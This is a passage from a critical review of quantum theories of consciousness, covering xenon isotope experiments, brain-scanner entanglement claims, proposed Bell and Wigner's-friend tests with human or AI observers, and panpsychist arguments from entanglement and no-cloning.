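But lithium-7 is also about a sixth heavier than lithium-6. The team dismissed this difference because both isotopes spread through water at the same measured rate, but Delacour and colleagues cite an older measurement in which the rates differed. The solutions contained about 250 times as much lithium as doctors aim for in a patient's blood. Even if nuclear spin does affect how calcium phosphate clumps, entanglement between neurons would be a much larger claim. In their 2026 review, Gassab and colleagues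 call the theory speculative and ask for evidence of the clusters in tissue, a measured coherence time and correlations that no classical mixture could produce.

### Xenon in mice

Xenon is an anaesthetic gas that hardly takes part in chemical reactions. In *Nuclear spin attenuates the anesthetic potency of xenon isotopes in mice* (2018), N. Li and colleagues compared four of its isotopes. Their measure was the concentration at which half the mice lost their righting reflex. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, by Smith and colleagues (2021), gives the results:

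| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration for half the mice |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-129 | ½ | 105% ± 7 |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99% ± 5 |
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70% ± 4 |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72% ± 5 |

The isotopes with spin were about 30 per cent less potent. Mass is an unlikely explanation, because the large jump in potency is between xenon-131 and xenon-132, which differ in mass by less than 1 per cent, and there is no jump between 132 and 134. But a mouse could not survive in 99 per cent xenon at normal pressure, let alone 105 per cent, so the two higher figures cannot come from mice just breathing those mixtures. The result needs to be independently repeated. Neven and colleagues want to base experiments of their own on it, but they still wrote "if confirmed" in their 2024 paper, *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*.

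Smith and colleagues propose that xenon acts through a radical pair, the kind of electron pair that birds may use to navigate, rather than through Fisher's clusters. Xenon would take part in an electron transfer that creates the pair. A xenon nucleus with spin acts as a tiny magnet, which changes how often the electrons switch between singlet and triplet states and therefore which chemical products they form. A likely site is the NMDA receptor, a protein that excites neurons and that xenon is known to block.

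Luca Turin and colleagues have some independent evidence that electrons are involved. They found that anaesthetics, including xenon, change the electron-spin signal of fruit flies. *Towards Quantum-Chemical Modeling of the Activity of Anesthetic Compounds* (2021) reports that xenon had this effect only when oxygen was present. The model's agreement with the mouse data is less impressive than it seems, because the model only has to reproduce two numbers, the relative potencies of xenon-129 and xenon-131. Straub and colleagues object that it does not connect the behaviour of the spins to any biological function that would put a mouse to sleep. Since magnetic fields affect radical pairs, one test would be whether a magnet changes the dose of xenon that mice need.

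Adams and Petruccione point out that a radical pair can affect chemistry without being entangled. If the mouse result holds up, nuclear spin matters to how one anaesthetic, xenon, works. But consciousness might still depend on ordinary signals between neurons, which xenon would interrupt through a spin-dependent reaction.

### Entanglement in a brain scanner?

In *Experimental indications of non-classical brain functions* (2022), Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez made a claim about consciousness itself, using reasoning from proposed tests of quantum gravity. If two quantum systems become entangled only through a third, the third cannot be classical. In their experiment, the two known systems were the nuclear spins of hydrogen atoms in the brain's water, and the third was an unknown brain process.

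Kerskens and Pérez scanned 40 volunteers with a magnetic resonance sequence that suppresses the usual signal and picks up correlations between spins. Bursts of signal appeared in time with the heartbeat, in a pattern that resembled the brain's known electrical response to each beat. The bursts did not match any ordinary type of scanner signal and depended on whether the person was awake. The researchers concluded that they might have detected entanglement produced by brain functions related to consciousness.

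The main objection is that the signal does not establish entanglement. Scanners can detect correlated spins in plain water, and physicists can explain such signals classically, as the effect of the water's own magnetisation on its spins. At body temperature the spins are also almost completely random. In a typical hospital scanner, out of every 100,000 hydrogen nuclei, only about one more points along the field than against it. Radio pulses can therefore raise the probability that two such nuclei are in the singlet state to only a few millionths above ¼, but entanglement between them requires more than ½. Kerskens and Pérez tried to get round this limit by suppressing the classical part of the signal, but that does not show that the rest is quantum.

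Their argument also requires that no classical process could have produced the bursts. Each heartbeat changes blood flow and moves the brain slightly, and both heartbeat and blood flow change when a person falls asleep. An unfamiliar classical effect of the pulse therefore seems more likely than an unknown quantum process.

### Tunnelling at the synapse

Beck and Eccles's proposal of 1992 starts from the fact that a nerve impulse often fails to release any transmitter at a given synapse. They suggested that release begins when a particle tunnels through an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. For a barrier of width w and height V above the particle's energy, the probability is roughly

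e^(−2w√(2mV)/ħ)

The chance of getting through the barrier depends strongly on the particle's mass m. If the barrier is one nanometre wide and 0.1 electron volts high, an electron gets through about 4 per cent of the time and a proton about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. The theory therefore works only if an electron, or something nearly as light, controls the release.

Neither the tunnelling nor the added claim about conscious intentions has much support. The amount of calcium that enters the synapse strongly affects the chance of release, and random molecular motion can explain the failures without tunnelling. Beck and Eccles gave no law for how much intentions change the probability of release, and they didn't explain how a mind would pick out the right synapses among trillions.

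### Memory as an ordered state

In 1967 the physicists Luigi Ricciardi and Hiroomi Umezawa proposed a quantum theory of memory modelled on magnets. The laws governing iron favour no direction, but when a piece of iron is magnetised, its atoms line up in one direction and stay that way because any large change would take energy. Quantum field theory describes this order through collective waves that need almost no energy to start. Ricciardi and Umezawa thought that a stimulus similarly puts the brain into an ordered state, and that a later, weaker stimulus recalls the memory by exciting waves of this kind. In later versions of the theory, the electric dipoles of water and other molecules line up to form the ordered state.

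The original model could store very little, because each new memory would overwrite the last. In 1995 Giuseppe Vitiello solved this by including the brain's constant exchange of energy with its surroundings. His mathematics represents the environment as a mirror image, or "double", of the brain's fields, which allows an unlimited number of different ordered states to coexist. The 1967 theory covered only memory, but Vitiello also suggested that consciousness arises from the continual interaction between the brain and its double.

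Decoherence threatens these models less than it threatens Orch OR. A magnet works at room temperature because its order does not depend on a superposition of different alignments, and in Vitiello's model the neurons themselves are classical. The difficulty is that water molecules change which neighbors they bond to within trillionths of a second, and nobody has found lasting order among their dipoles on the scale of a brain region. Neuroscientists can already trace many memories to changes in the strength of synapses, and they can weaken a memory in an animal by reversing those changes. The field models include no account of what the dipoles would add.

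## Could an effect of consciousness on quantum outcomes be measured?

Beck and Eccles thought that intentions change the odds of quantum events in the brain, but gave no law for the change. Kent has written one down, though only as an illustration. The law extends his cartoon model, in which cells of space carry elementary experiences when nearby densities of matter meet certain conditions. He and others have also suggested experiments that might reveal an effect of this general kind.

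### A bias towards histories with more experience

In the extended cartoon, a history D is a complete list of which experiences occur, where and when. Quantum theory gives each history a probability P_q(D). Kent supposes that the true probability is

P_true(D) = C · P_q(D) · A(D)

The weight A(D) depends only on the experiences in the history, and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If A is slightly larger for histories with more experience, evolution will slightly favour conscious creatures, which is what Kent wants in order to answer James's argument. The shift in probabilities depends here on everything anyone ever experiences, whereas in Carroll's altered Born rule it depends on a mental feature of the present situation.

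Suppose a radioactive atom has a 30 per cent chance of decaying between midnight and one minute past. If it decays, an alarm wakes a woman at five instead of six. The two histories are otherwise the same, and her extra hour of experience raises A from 1 to 1.02.

| | No decay | Decay |
|---|---|---|
| P_q | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| A | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| P_q × A | 0.700 | 0.306 |
| P_true | 0.696 | 0.304 |

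The products in the third row add up to 1.006, so C is 1/1.006. An experimenter would need about 300,000 nights to detect this shift at five standard errors, the usual threshold for a discovery in physics. If the extra hour added a thousandth as much to A, she would need a million times as many nights.

Now suppose somebody disconnects the alarm at four o'clock. The woman sleeps until six either way, so the weights are equal and the chance of decay is 0.300 again. The frequency of decays at midnight therefore depends on what somebody does four hours later. If the woman and her alarm were on a distant planet, somebody there could disconnect it before light from Earth arrived, and so affect the decays on Earth faster than light. Kent admits that his rule can have both consequences. His rule makes sense only if one treats the whole of space and time as given at once, which leaves our impression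 that time passes unexplained.

He also admits that the rule does not reduce to a simple rule for part of the universe. To compare two possible offspring of an animal, one would have to count their experiences, those of all their descendants, and those of every other creature they affect. This makes the alarm experiment hard to interpret. The woman might go to bed an hour earlier the next day, which would cancel the difference in A.

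### Observers who see their results too far apart

A more practical suggestion of Kent's is a Bell experiment with human observers. In a Bell experiment, two distant stations each receive one particle from an entangled pair. Each station makes one of two measurements, and every result is +1 or −1. Suppose that a result depends only on the choice made at that station and on properties that the particles brought with them. Then each pair has definite answers to all four measurements, X and X′ at one station and Y and Y′ at the other, and

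X′Y′ + X′Y + XY′ − XY = X′(Y′ + Y) + X(Y′ − Y)

One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Quantum theory predicts averages of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and many experiments have found values above 2.

Kent points out that past experiments don't rule out the hypothesis that collapse requires a conscious observer and has effects that spread no faster than light. People looked at the results so late that a collapse at one station could have influenced the other. Kent wants a person at each station to choose the measurement and see the result before light could travel between the stations. If the hypothesis is right, the average should fall to 2 or below.

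A person takes about a tenth of a second to become aware of a result. Light travels more than twice the Earth's diameter in that time, so two observers on Earth would be too close together, but an observer on the Moon, 1.3 light-seconds away, would be far enough. Most of the photons would be lost on the way, and the average would be misleading if those that arrived were not a fair sample. Nobody has done the experiment with people, although in 2008 Daniel Salart and colleagues ran a version designed for gravity-related collapse and got the usual quantum result. The same result with people would rule out conscious collapse whose effects travel at or below the speed of light, but not Chalmers and McQueen's theory, in which a collapse in one observer immediately fixes the result for the other.

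### Two hundred people with headsets

Another loophole concerns how the stations choose their measurements. A random number generator is a physical device, and its earlier state might determine its output. Information about that state could reach the other station in time to influence the result there. In *Bell inequalities with retarded settings* (2015), the physicist Lucien Hardy gave a model of how this could work. Let a and b be the angles of the two measurements. Let a_r and b_r be the angles one would predict from the latest information that light could have brought to the opposite station. In the model, the average product of the two results is

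E = −½[cos(a − b_r) + cos(a_r − b)]

When the predictions are correct, this equals −cos(a − b), exactly as in quantum theory. Bell's limit applies again if something unpredictable changes the angles at the last moment. Hardy suggests that a non-physical mind could do this by putting new information into the brain.

Hardy (2017), in *Proposal to use Humans to switch settings in a Bell experiment*, describes how to test this with stations about 100 kilometres apart. At each end, 100 people wear headsets that record the electrical activity of their brains, and these signals switch the measurement. The relevant cases are those in which people have changed both settings so recently that light has not yet carried the news across. They make up a fraction

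α = N_A N_B r² τ_A τ_B

of the total. N_A and N_B are the numbers of people, r is how often each person changes the setting, and τ_A and τ_B are the times available at the two ends. Hardy takes the times from a 2010 experiment in the Canary Islands, where they work out at 20 and 480 microseconds. With ten changes per person per second, α is about 0.01. The original experiment took ten minutes to exceed Bell's limit by 16 standard deviations, so the version with people would take about 16 hours. Two hours would be enough for six standard deviations.

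The figure of ten changes a second rests on little more than the typical frequency of brain waves. If a mind intervened only once a second, the experiment would take over two months. Electrical interference from the headsets could also weaken the correlations and so imitate the effect. To check for this, Hardy would replay recordings of the same brain signals, and in other runs delay the signals long enough for light to travel between the two sides. A real effect should disappear in both cases. He also wants to search the recordings for patterns that mark a mind's interventions. If experimenters try enough patterns, one will probably show a deviation by chance, so they would have to confirm any deviation with new data.

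In 2016, members of the public chose settings over the internet for the BIG Bell Test experiments, but information about their choices had time to reach both stations. Nobody seems to have carried out Hardy's version. Even when optimistic, he puts the chance of a deviation at 1 to 2 per cent. A deviation would require both a non-physical mind and a physical world that otherwise fixes the settings in advance, so finding none would be evidence only against the two assumptions together. Most dualists have no reason to believe that the physical world otherwise fixes the settings in advance.

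### Does a quantum computer favour some outputs?

*Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* (Neven, Read and Rees, 2021) proposes the search for anomalous outputs from quantum computers that Kent calls a "serious proposal". Hartmut Neven works on quantum computers at Google. Like James, he and his co-authors start from the fact that what is good for an organism tends to feel pleasant. They think the simplest explanation is that organisms can choose pleasant states, and they suppose that all matter has some such ability.

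They propose preparing a Dicke state, an equal superposition of all strings of n bits that contain exactly w ones. With four bits and two ones, there are six such strings:

0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100

Each of the six strings has an amplitude of 1/√6 and should appear in a sixth of the runs. If some appeared more often, the processor might be making them more likely. With 100 bits, 50 of them ones, there are about 10²⁹ possible strings, so hardly any would appear twice in a million runs. Experimenters would have to look for features that many of the strings share, such as a tendency for ones to occur side by side.

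Faulty hardware would produce such features too. For example, a bit in state 1 tends to decay to 0, and some parts of a processor are less reliable than others. Neven and colleagues recognise this problem, but they don't predict which strings a processor should favour, so nobody could tell a preference from an undiscovered fault. Even a pattern that no fault could explain would be evidence only of new physics. Neven and colleagues expect physicists would respond by adding a new force to the equations.

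They also argue that preferences could go undetected in systems of about 100 quantum bits, because no computer could calculate the probabilities. But the Born rule fixes the probabilities whether or not anyone can calculate them, so a preference that altered them would break the rule even if undetected.

In 2021 Neven and colleagues said that Google's processors could run the test, but they suspected most of their colleagues would think it a waste of time. They reported no data. Finding the strings equally common would rule out a large bias in that state on that machine. It would provide almost no evidence about brains, since there is no independent reason to think the processor is conscious.

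### Connecting a brain to a quantum processor

In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven and eight co-authors make the bolder conjecture that an experience occurs whenever a superposition forms, rather than when it collapses. They argue that if a collapse gave every part of an entangled system an experience, someone could send messages faster than light by measuring one part. One co-author, Christof Koch, had argued in 2006 that the brain does not use quantum computation.

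They want to entangle a person's brain with a quantum processor. If the state of the relevant part of the brain has N dimensions and the processor's state has M, their joint state has N × M dimensions, and each extra quantum bit doubles that number. They predict that the person will have a richer experience, one that takes more bits to describe. They would also measure the processor while asking her how she feels. If she reports pleasant states more often than unpleasant ones, this might indicate that she can influence the outcome.

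A volunteer who expected a richer experience might well report one, and the connection might stimulate her neurons directly. The experimenters would need sessions with the same connection but no entanglement, and neither she nor the interviewer should know which sessions used entanglement.

The proposal also has a problem in principle because it keeps standard quantum theory, in which nothing done to one system can change the statistics of another once the two have stopped interacting. If the experimenters break the connection and then destroy the entanglement by measuring the processor, the probabilities of everything the volunteer might say stay the same. So if she reports a richer experience, she does so because of the connection's effect on her neurons, and her report is no evidence that entanglement itself adds to experience.

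Looking for an excess of pleasant states would be a better test, but only if experimenters compared the results with the Born rule's predictions. People may feel good more than half the time for ordinary reasons. The experimenters would have to find out which processor results go with pleasant feelings, use the Born rule to calculate how often those results should occur, and show in new trials that they occur more often than that.

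Neven and his co-authors call the project technologically very challenging, and in 2024 they had no data. Their first step would be to connect two quantum bits only through a biological sample and see whether the bits become entangled. The sample could be a microtubule, a nerve cell or a brain organoid (a clump of about 100,000 neurons grown from stem cells). Kerskens and Pérez used the same reasoning with their brain scanner, but here the experimenters would control both quantum bits. If the bits became entangled, that would show that the sample can carry entanglement, though not that it feels anything. A negative result might only mean that the bits were connected to the wrong part of the sample. Neven and his co-authors also plan to repeat the xenon experiment on organoids and fruit flies.

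### Wigner's friend on a quantum computer

A test based on Wigner's friend has a much more precise prediction. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) describe its simplest form in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*. The friend, Charlie, sits in a sealed laboratory and measures one particle of an entangled pair. Far away, Bob measures the other in one of two ways, with results B₁ or B₂. Alice, outside the laboratory, can ask what Charlie saw and take that as her result, A₁. Or she can reverse everything that happened in the laboratory, including Charlie's memory, and measure the particle herself, with result A₂.

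Two assumptions, together known as Local Friendliness, limit the results:

- **Absoluteness of observed events:** what Charlie saw is a single fact for everyone, even if Alice later erases it.
- **Local agency:** a free choice is not correlated with any relevant event that light from the choice could not reach.

Writing ⟨ ⟩ for an average over many runs, they imply that

S = −⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ − 2 ≤ 0

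To see why, take the runs in which Charlie saw +1. This is a fact whatever Alice does next, so we can set A₁ to +1 in all of them. The four averages then combine into the average of

−B₁(1 + A₂) + B₂(1 − A₂)

Neither B₁ nor B₂ ever exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the average total is at most (1 + A₂) + (1 − A₂) = 2. (Local agency allows us to combine runs in which Alice and Bob chose differently.) The same limit holds when Charlie saw −1.

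The Local Friendliness theorem is harder to escape than Bell's because it needs only an answer that Charlie actually got, while Bell's argument needed definite answers to measurements that nobody made. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) describes the theorem as being as rigorous as Bell's. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) explains that when each side has three measurements to choose from, some results break Bell's limit but are still compatible with Local Friendliness.

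If the Schrödinger equation holds for Charlie, S can reach 0.83. If Charlie's observation collapses the state, Alice can't restore the original entanglement. With the measurement angles that Laux and Cavalcanti use, both averages involving A₂ are then zero, and S is −0.59.

A human could hardly play Charlie. Scott Aaronson argued in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a living brain interacts too strongly with its surroundings, so the person's mind would first have to be transferred to a quantum computer. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel therefore propose using a human-level artificial intelligence on a quantum computer, which they call QUALL-E, in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem* (2023). They replace the absoluteness of observed events with three assumptions about thoughts. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024)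 sets these out. The first is that a thought depends on a physical process in a limited region of space and time. The second is that my own communicable thoughts are absolutely real. The third is that anyone whose cognitive ability at least matches mine also has thoughts, which are as real as mine when they communicate them.

In *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, Kent (2023) replies that the theorem must also exclude the possibility that the number of thinkers changes during the experiment. He adds that the case for the assumptions depends on consciousness, not cognitive ability. This limits what the experiment could show about experience, because if QUALL-E were clever but felt nothing, even someone who believed that consciousness causes collapse would expect S to reach 0.83.

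Artificial intelligence has advanced quickly since the proposal, but quantum computers are still far too small. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* places the experiment in "the realm of science fiction" for the foreseeable future. Meanwhile, physicists are testing simpler friends. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) reports earlier tests of this kind. Laux and Cavalcanti gave the friend simple tasks and ran four programs on an IBM quantum computer:

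| Charlie's program | S, simulated with noise | S, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a switch according to what it observed | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Guesses its next observation from the last | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Places a fixed bet on its next observation | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Adjusts the bet to its last observation | 0.66 | 0.31 |

All four broke the limit of 0. The measured value falls as the programs become more complex, roughly as Wigner might have expected, but ordinary noise is a much more likely explanation, because running and reversing the simplest program takes four operations on pairs of quantum bits and the most complex takes eight. But a collapse in about a quarter of the runs would produce a similar gap between simulation and measurement for the last program, and Laux and Cavalcanti acknowledge that their data do not rule out an extra effect of complexity. Alice and Bob were also on the same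 chip, when they should have been about 1.8 kilometres apart, and the chip generated their choices.

If QUALL-E broke the limit in a properly separated experiment, at least one assumption would have to be rejected. Many-worlds theorists already reject the absoluteness of observed events, and pilot-wave theorists reject local agency. The result would also show that human-level thinking does not by itself cause collapse, though a brain still might if consciousness needs biology. If S stayed below 0 and noise could not explain it, the experimenters would have to run an equally large program that did nothing intelligent, to rule out size alone as the cause, as in ordinary objective collapse theories. Chalmers and McQueen's experiment with a pair of units does not need an intelligent friend, but only because it relies on integrated information theory.

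### Long odds

In *Quanta and Qualia*, Kent gave a 15 per cent chance that something specifically to do with consciousness causes deviations from quantum theory, and a 3 per cent chance that anyone would detect them within 50 years. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, he later gave credences of 0.2 to new laws connected with consciousness and 0.15 to laws that would allow an effective consciousness meter. The later figures imply a three in four chance of a usable meter if the laws exist. That seems optimistic for an effect he expects to be very subtle. He wants people to find any such physics before AI takes over research, because the physics might make computers much more powerful and people can probably steer that development better while they still design the AI systems.

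Kent and Hardy both argue that a positive result would be important enough to justify experiments that are unlikely to produce one. This is reasonable for a test that needs a few days on an existing quantum computer, but less so for one that needs an observer on the Moon.

Ordinary quantum results in all these experiments would count only against theories in which experience changes the statistics, and only for the systems tested and effects large enough to detect. They would not show that consciousness has no effects. Physicalists think that pain makes people cry out through the known laws, and Goff's first version of panpsychism also leaves those laws unchanged. Epiphenomenalists expect ordinary results too.

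Kent could make A closer to 1, but if it is too close, the bias will be too weak to help explain evolution. Biologists find that chance usually outweighs an advantage much smaller than one divided by the number of breeding animals. In a population of 10,000, the bias would have to change a conscious animal's prospects by about one part in 10,000 over its lifetime. Even that effect could be spread over so many quantum events in the brain that it would be far too small to detect in any one of them.

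## Would a quantum theory explain experience better than a classical one?

Suppose experimenters confirmed every physical claim of Orch OR. They would find that superpositions in a patient's microtubules last 25 milliseconds and collapse when the theory predicts, that an anaesthetic stops them, and that they start again as she wakes up. Doctors would then have an excellent test for consciousness. But one could still ask why these collapses hurt when she burns her hand, just as one can now ask why the firing of certain neurons hurts.

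### Why should a quantum event hurt?

Chalmers raised this parity objection in 1995 against attempts to solve the hard problem with a special physical ingredient such as chaos, non-computable processes or quantum mechanics. He allowed that randomness and entanglement might help a brain make arbitrary choices or combine information, but those are functions, and explaining them is one of the easy problems. He suspected that quantum theories appeal to people partly through a "Law of Minimization of Mystery", the thought that consciousness and quantum mechanics are both mysterious and so perhaps have a common source. In 1996 he added that this thought is more tempting because the puzzles of quantum theory seem to involve observers.

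Grush and Churchland wondered in 1995 why the microtubule theory was so popular outside neuroscience, since it is even more reductionist than a theory about networks of neurons. They guessed that people find ions crossing a membrane too mundane to be the source of the self. Their guess about motives is speculative, but a microtubule is as much a piece of matter as a synapse. Carroll thinks Orch OR deals with first-person experience no differently from any other physical account. Kent noted that the hard problem would arise in Newton's physics too.

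The objection does not favour classical theories. A physicalist who identifies pain with a brain process can identify it with a wavefunction collapse as easily as with a pattern of neural firing. To do better than a classical theory, a quantum theory has to explain some feature of experience that classical physics cannot.

Stapp's *The hard problem*, a reply to Chalmers, starts from the fact that the laws of classical mechanics do not refer to anyone's experiences. But the Schrödinger equation doesn't either. Georgiev's more developed argument, in *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (2025), is that a classical brain would do exactly the same things whether or not it produced experiences, so the experiences would have no effects. This argument resembles Carroll's comparison of two worlds.

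Georgiev recognises that quantum physics alone would not help with the hard problem, which would return if particles without experience produced experience under special conditions. He therefore identifies experience with the brain's quantum state and regards the visible brain as what that state looks like from outside. But this identification removes the problem without relying on quantum physics. Georgiev himself says that someone who identified experience with classical particles would also have no hard problem and could say that experience has effects. He prefers quantum theory because he thinks only it leaves room for privacy and free choice.

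On this view all particles have experience, and nothing can switch it off. A homogenised dead brain is a collection of random elementary experiences without memory. Georgiev then needs to explain what combines the experiences in a living brain into one mind, and what an anaesthetic does to that mind.

### Can entanglement make one mind out of many?

William James gave the classic illustration of the combination problem in *The Principles of Psychology*. Twelve men each receive one word of a sentence, and each thinks of his word as hard as he can. Nobody is conscious of the whole sentence, however close together the men stand.

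In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers divides the problem into three parts. Panpsychists have to explain how separate subjects combine into one, how the few basic qualities that particles might have produce every colour and smell, and why experience is not structured like brain tissue. They also face a version of the zombie argument, because one can apparently conceive of a person whose particles all have tiny experiences while the person has none. Panpsychists who rejected physicalism because zombies are conceivable can hardly ignore this argument.

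Some replies do not involve quantum theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem* describes the idea that a brain shares its parts' experiences the way an office chair shares its parts' weight. A chair with a 20-pound base and a 20-pound seat weighs 40 pounds, not 80, because the chair's weight isn't added to that of its parts. But the idea doesn't explain why the shared experiences belong to one point of view.

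William Seager, who named the combination problem in 1995, pointed out that when two particles become entangled, in a sense neither still exists as a fundamental thing. If minds merged in the same way, nobody would have to explain how small minds combine into a large one, because the small minds would no longer exist. Chalmers considers this worth taking seriously, but notes that the large mind would then itself be fundamental and not a combination of others.

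In *Hard Problem and Free Will* (2020), the physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and the microprocessor designer Federico Faggin turn this idea into a precise rule. They identify an experience with a pure quantum state, one that a single wave function describes completely. They argue that a person has one definite experience at a time, whereas a mixture of states only expresses someone's uncertainty about which state a system is in. Seeing a blurred coin, for example, is as definite an experience as seeing a sharp one. On their account, a mind is a system that is in a pure state, changes in a way that keeps it pure, and has no part that meets these conditions by itself.

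Take the electron and pointer from the earlier example:

0.6 |up⟩|U⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩|D⟩

The pair is in a pure state. The electron alone is in a mixture, 36 per cent up and 64 per cent down. One measure of purity is the sum of the squared probabilities, here

0.36² + 0.64² ≈ 0.54

A pure state scores 1, and the lowest possible score for a two-state system is 0.5. Under the rule, the electron is not a mind, but the pair could be. If the joint state were |up⟩|U⟩, each would have a pure state and there could be two minds. Quantum theory has an advantage here over classical physics, where a full description of the parts is always a full description of the whole, so nothing in the physics distinguishes one thing from two.

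One objection is that the rule allows minds in unlikely places. In 2017 physicists used a satellite to send entangled photons to two stations 1,200 kilometres apart, and by this rule each pair could have been a single mind until someone measured it. The two electrons in a helium atom are entangled too. D'Ariano and Faggin are panpsychists, so they can accept such simple minds.

Quantum theories that identify a mind with a pure state have trouble with brains, because decoherence is itself entanglement with the surroundings. As soon as a water molecule bounces off the relevant part of a brain, that part is no longer in a pure state. The smallest pure system then includes the molecule, and soon whatever the molecule hits. D'Ariano and Faggin say that a mind can have only classical interactions with its surroundings, because otherwise it becomes part of a larger mind until something separates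 them. They don't explain what would keep the interactions classical. They also expect a conscious quantum state to last about a second, which is ten trillion times longer than Tegmark's estimate for microtubules.

Chalmers makes a similar point in a passage that Qualia Computing's *Binding Quiddities* (2019) quotes. Brains do not seem to contain stable entanglement on the scale required, and on some interpretations of quantum mechanics the entangled whole is the entire universe. A panpsychist could accept that the universe is one mind, but would then have to explain why it contains separate people.

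Entanglement also does little to explain the content of experience. D'Ariano and Faggin suggest that entangling a red up-arrow with a green down-arrow would produce an entirely new quality, different from a yellow arrow pointing right. They warn readers not to take the example literally, since coloured lights normally mix by intensity, not by amplitude. They offer no rule for identifying which quantum state is the experience of red.

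### Is experience private because nobody can copy a quantum state?

D'Ariano and Faggin take it as a principle that no one else could feel the woman's burn, even with unlimited technology. They argue that anyone who could read information without disturbing it could read it repeatedly, learn all of it and make copies. Classical information can be read this way, so they conclude that the information in experience must be quantum.

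The no-cloning theorem shows why quantum states are different. Suppose a machine copies an electron's spin onto a blank electron, so that an up electron gives |up⟩|up⟩ and a down electron gives |down⟩|down⟩. The Schrödinger equation treats each part of a superposition separately, so an electron in the state 0.6 |up⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩ must give

0.6 |up⟩|up⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩|down⟩

Two true copies would instead be in the state

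0.36 |up⟩|up⟩ + 0.48 |up⟩|down⟩ + 0.48 |down⟩|up⟩ + 0.64 |down⟩|down⟩

The results differ, so no machine can copy every unknown quantum state.

Holevo's theorem limits what an outsider can learn from the original. A measurement on n quantum bits yields at most n ordinary bits of information. Ten quantum bits can therefore reveal no more than ten bits, although a description of their state requires 1,024 amplitudes. A person who tries to remember an experience has the same difficulty. D'Ariano and Faggin think long-term memory is classical, so the brain has to measure the experienced state, store the result and later build a new state from it. If the state has d dimensions and the brain prepares it M times while the person pays attention, the average match between the original and the rebuilt state is at best

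(M + 1)/(M + d)

where 1 is perfect. For ten quantum bits, d is 1,024, so a single preparation gives 0.002 and a thousand give about 0.5. D'Ariano and Faggin hope to estimate d from how well people recall brief experiences. That would not show that the experiences were quantum, because classical memories lose detail too.

These theorems are correct, but they protect only unknown states. Someone who knows how an electron was prepared can prepare any number of others in the same state. In D'Ariano and Faggin's model, each new conscious state is determined by the previous one, signals from the senses and memory, and a random outcome that they identify with free will and regard as public. An outsider who knew the state at one moment and recorded all the later signals and outcomes could calculate every later state. Conscious states are therefore private only as long as outsiders lack this information,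 although they were supposed to be private in principle.

The no-cloning theorem also doesn't rule out moving a quantum state. Quantum teleportation destroys the original state and recreates it elsewhere, and D'Ariano and Faggin accept that a teleported person would be the same individual.

Privacy also has a simpler explanation, which is that knowing about a state is different from being in it. A surgeon who knew everything about the woman's brain would still not be in pain, and this would be just as true if her brain were classical. Georgiev adds that if words could fully convey an experience, we could restore a blind person's sight by talking to her. But a description of digestion doesn't digest anything either, and that isn't a reason to think digestion is a quantum process.

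D'Ariano and Faggin mention *Magic Eye* pictures as a possible test. In these pictures, a hidden shape looks convex or concave depending on whether the viewer's eyes converge or diverge. They consider the two views complementary, like a particle's vertical and sideways spin. However, ordinary optics explains the switch, because changing how the eyes converge reverses the differences between the two eyes' images, which the brain uses to judge depth.

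### Experience as part of physical events

Another claimed advantage of quantum theory is that it gives experience a role in physical events. Hameroff and Penrose associate an elementary experience with every gravity-related collapse. They connect this idea with the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought the world consists of brief "occasions of experience". Their proposal makes the connection between collapse and experience a basic law, of the kind Chalmers proposed.

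A classical theorist could also propose a basic law, for example one that links experience to integrated information. But collapse would be a definite event with its own fundamental law, so Hameroff and Penrose come closer than most neuroscientists to meeting Kent's demand for a simple rule. Their formula gives only the time of a collapse, however, and doesn't determine whether the experience is pain or the taste of coffee.

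Georgiev objects that in Orch OR the collapse produces experience, so experience arrives too late to choose the outcome and has no effects. This objection is fair if experience is separate from the collapse, but if experience is the collapse, it has all the effects that the collapse has. Georgiev thinks that experience is present throughout and chooses the outcome, in electrons as well as in people. But as long as the Born rule gives the odds, calling an outcome a choice changes no prediction and doesn't explain why people choose to avoid pain.

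The physicist David Bohm, who developed pilot-wave theory in 1952, had a different idea of how mind and matter are connected. He thought that objects and thoughts both unfold from a deeper "implicate order", and he illustrated this with a drop of ink in a cylinder of glycerine. Slowly turning the cylinder stretches the drop into a thread too fine to see, and turning it back makes the drop reappear. His example from experience was a melody, which we can hear only because earlier notes are still somehow present in our awareness of the current one.

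Bohm also saw something mind-like in the equations for particles. If R is the size of the wave and m is the particle's mass, the wave affects the particle through the quantum potential

Q = −(ħ²/2m)(∇²R)/R

Here ∇²R measures how R curves in space. If R doubles everywhere, the top and bottom of the fraction both double and Q stays the same. The effect therefore depends on the wave's form, not its strength. Bohm compared the particle to a ship that moves under its own power but steers by a radio signal. He called the wave's form "active information" and thought that even an electron has a rudimentary mental side.

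An autopilot also responds to the form of a signal, but few people think it feels anything. Particles in pilot-wave theory don't act back on the wave, so Bohm had to suppose further levels through which mind and matter could influence each other. He gave no equations for the levels he associated with the mind, so the implicate order is a philosophical picture with no predictions about experience.

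### Does either puzzle undermine the idea of one objective world?

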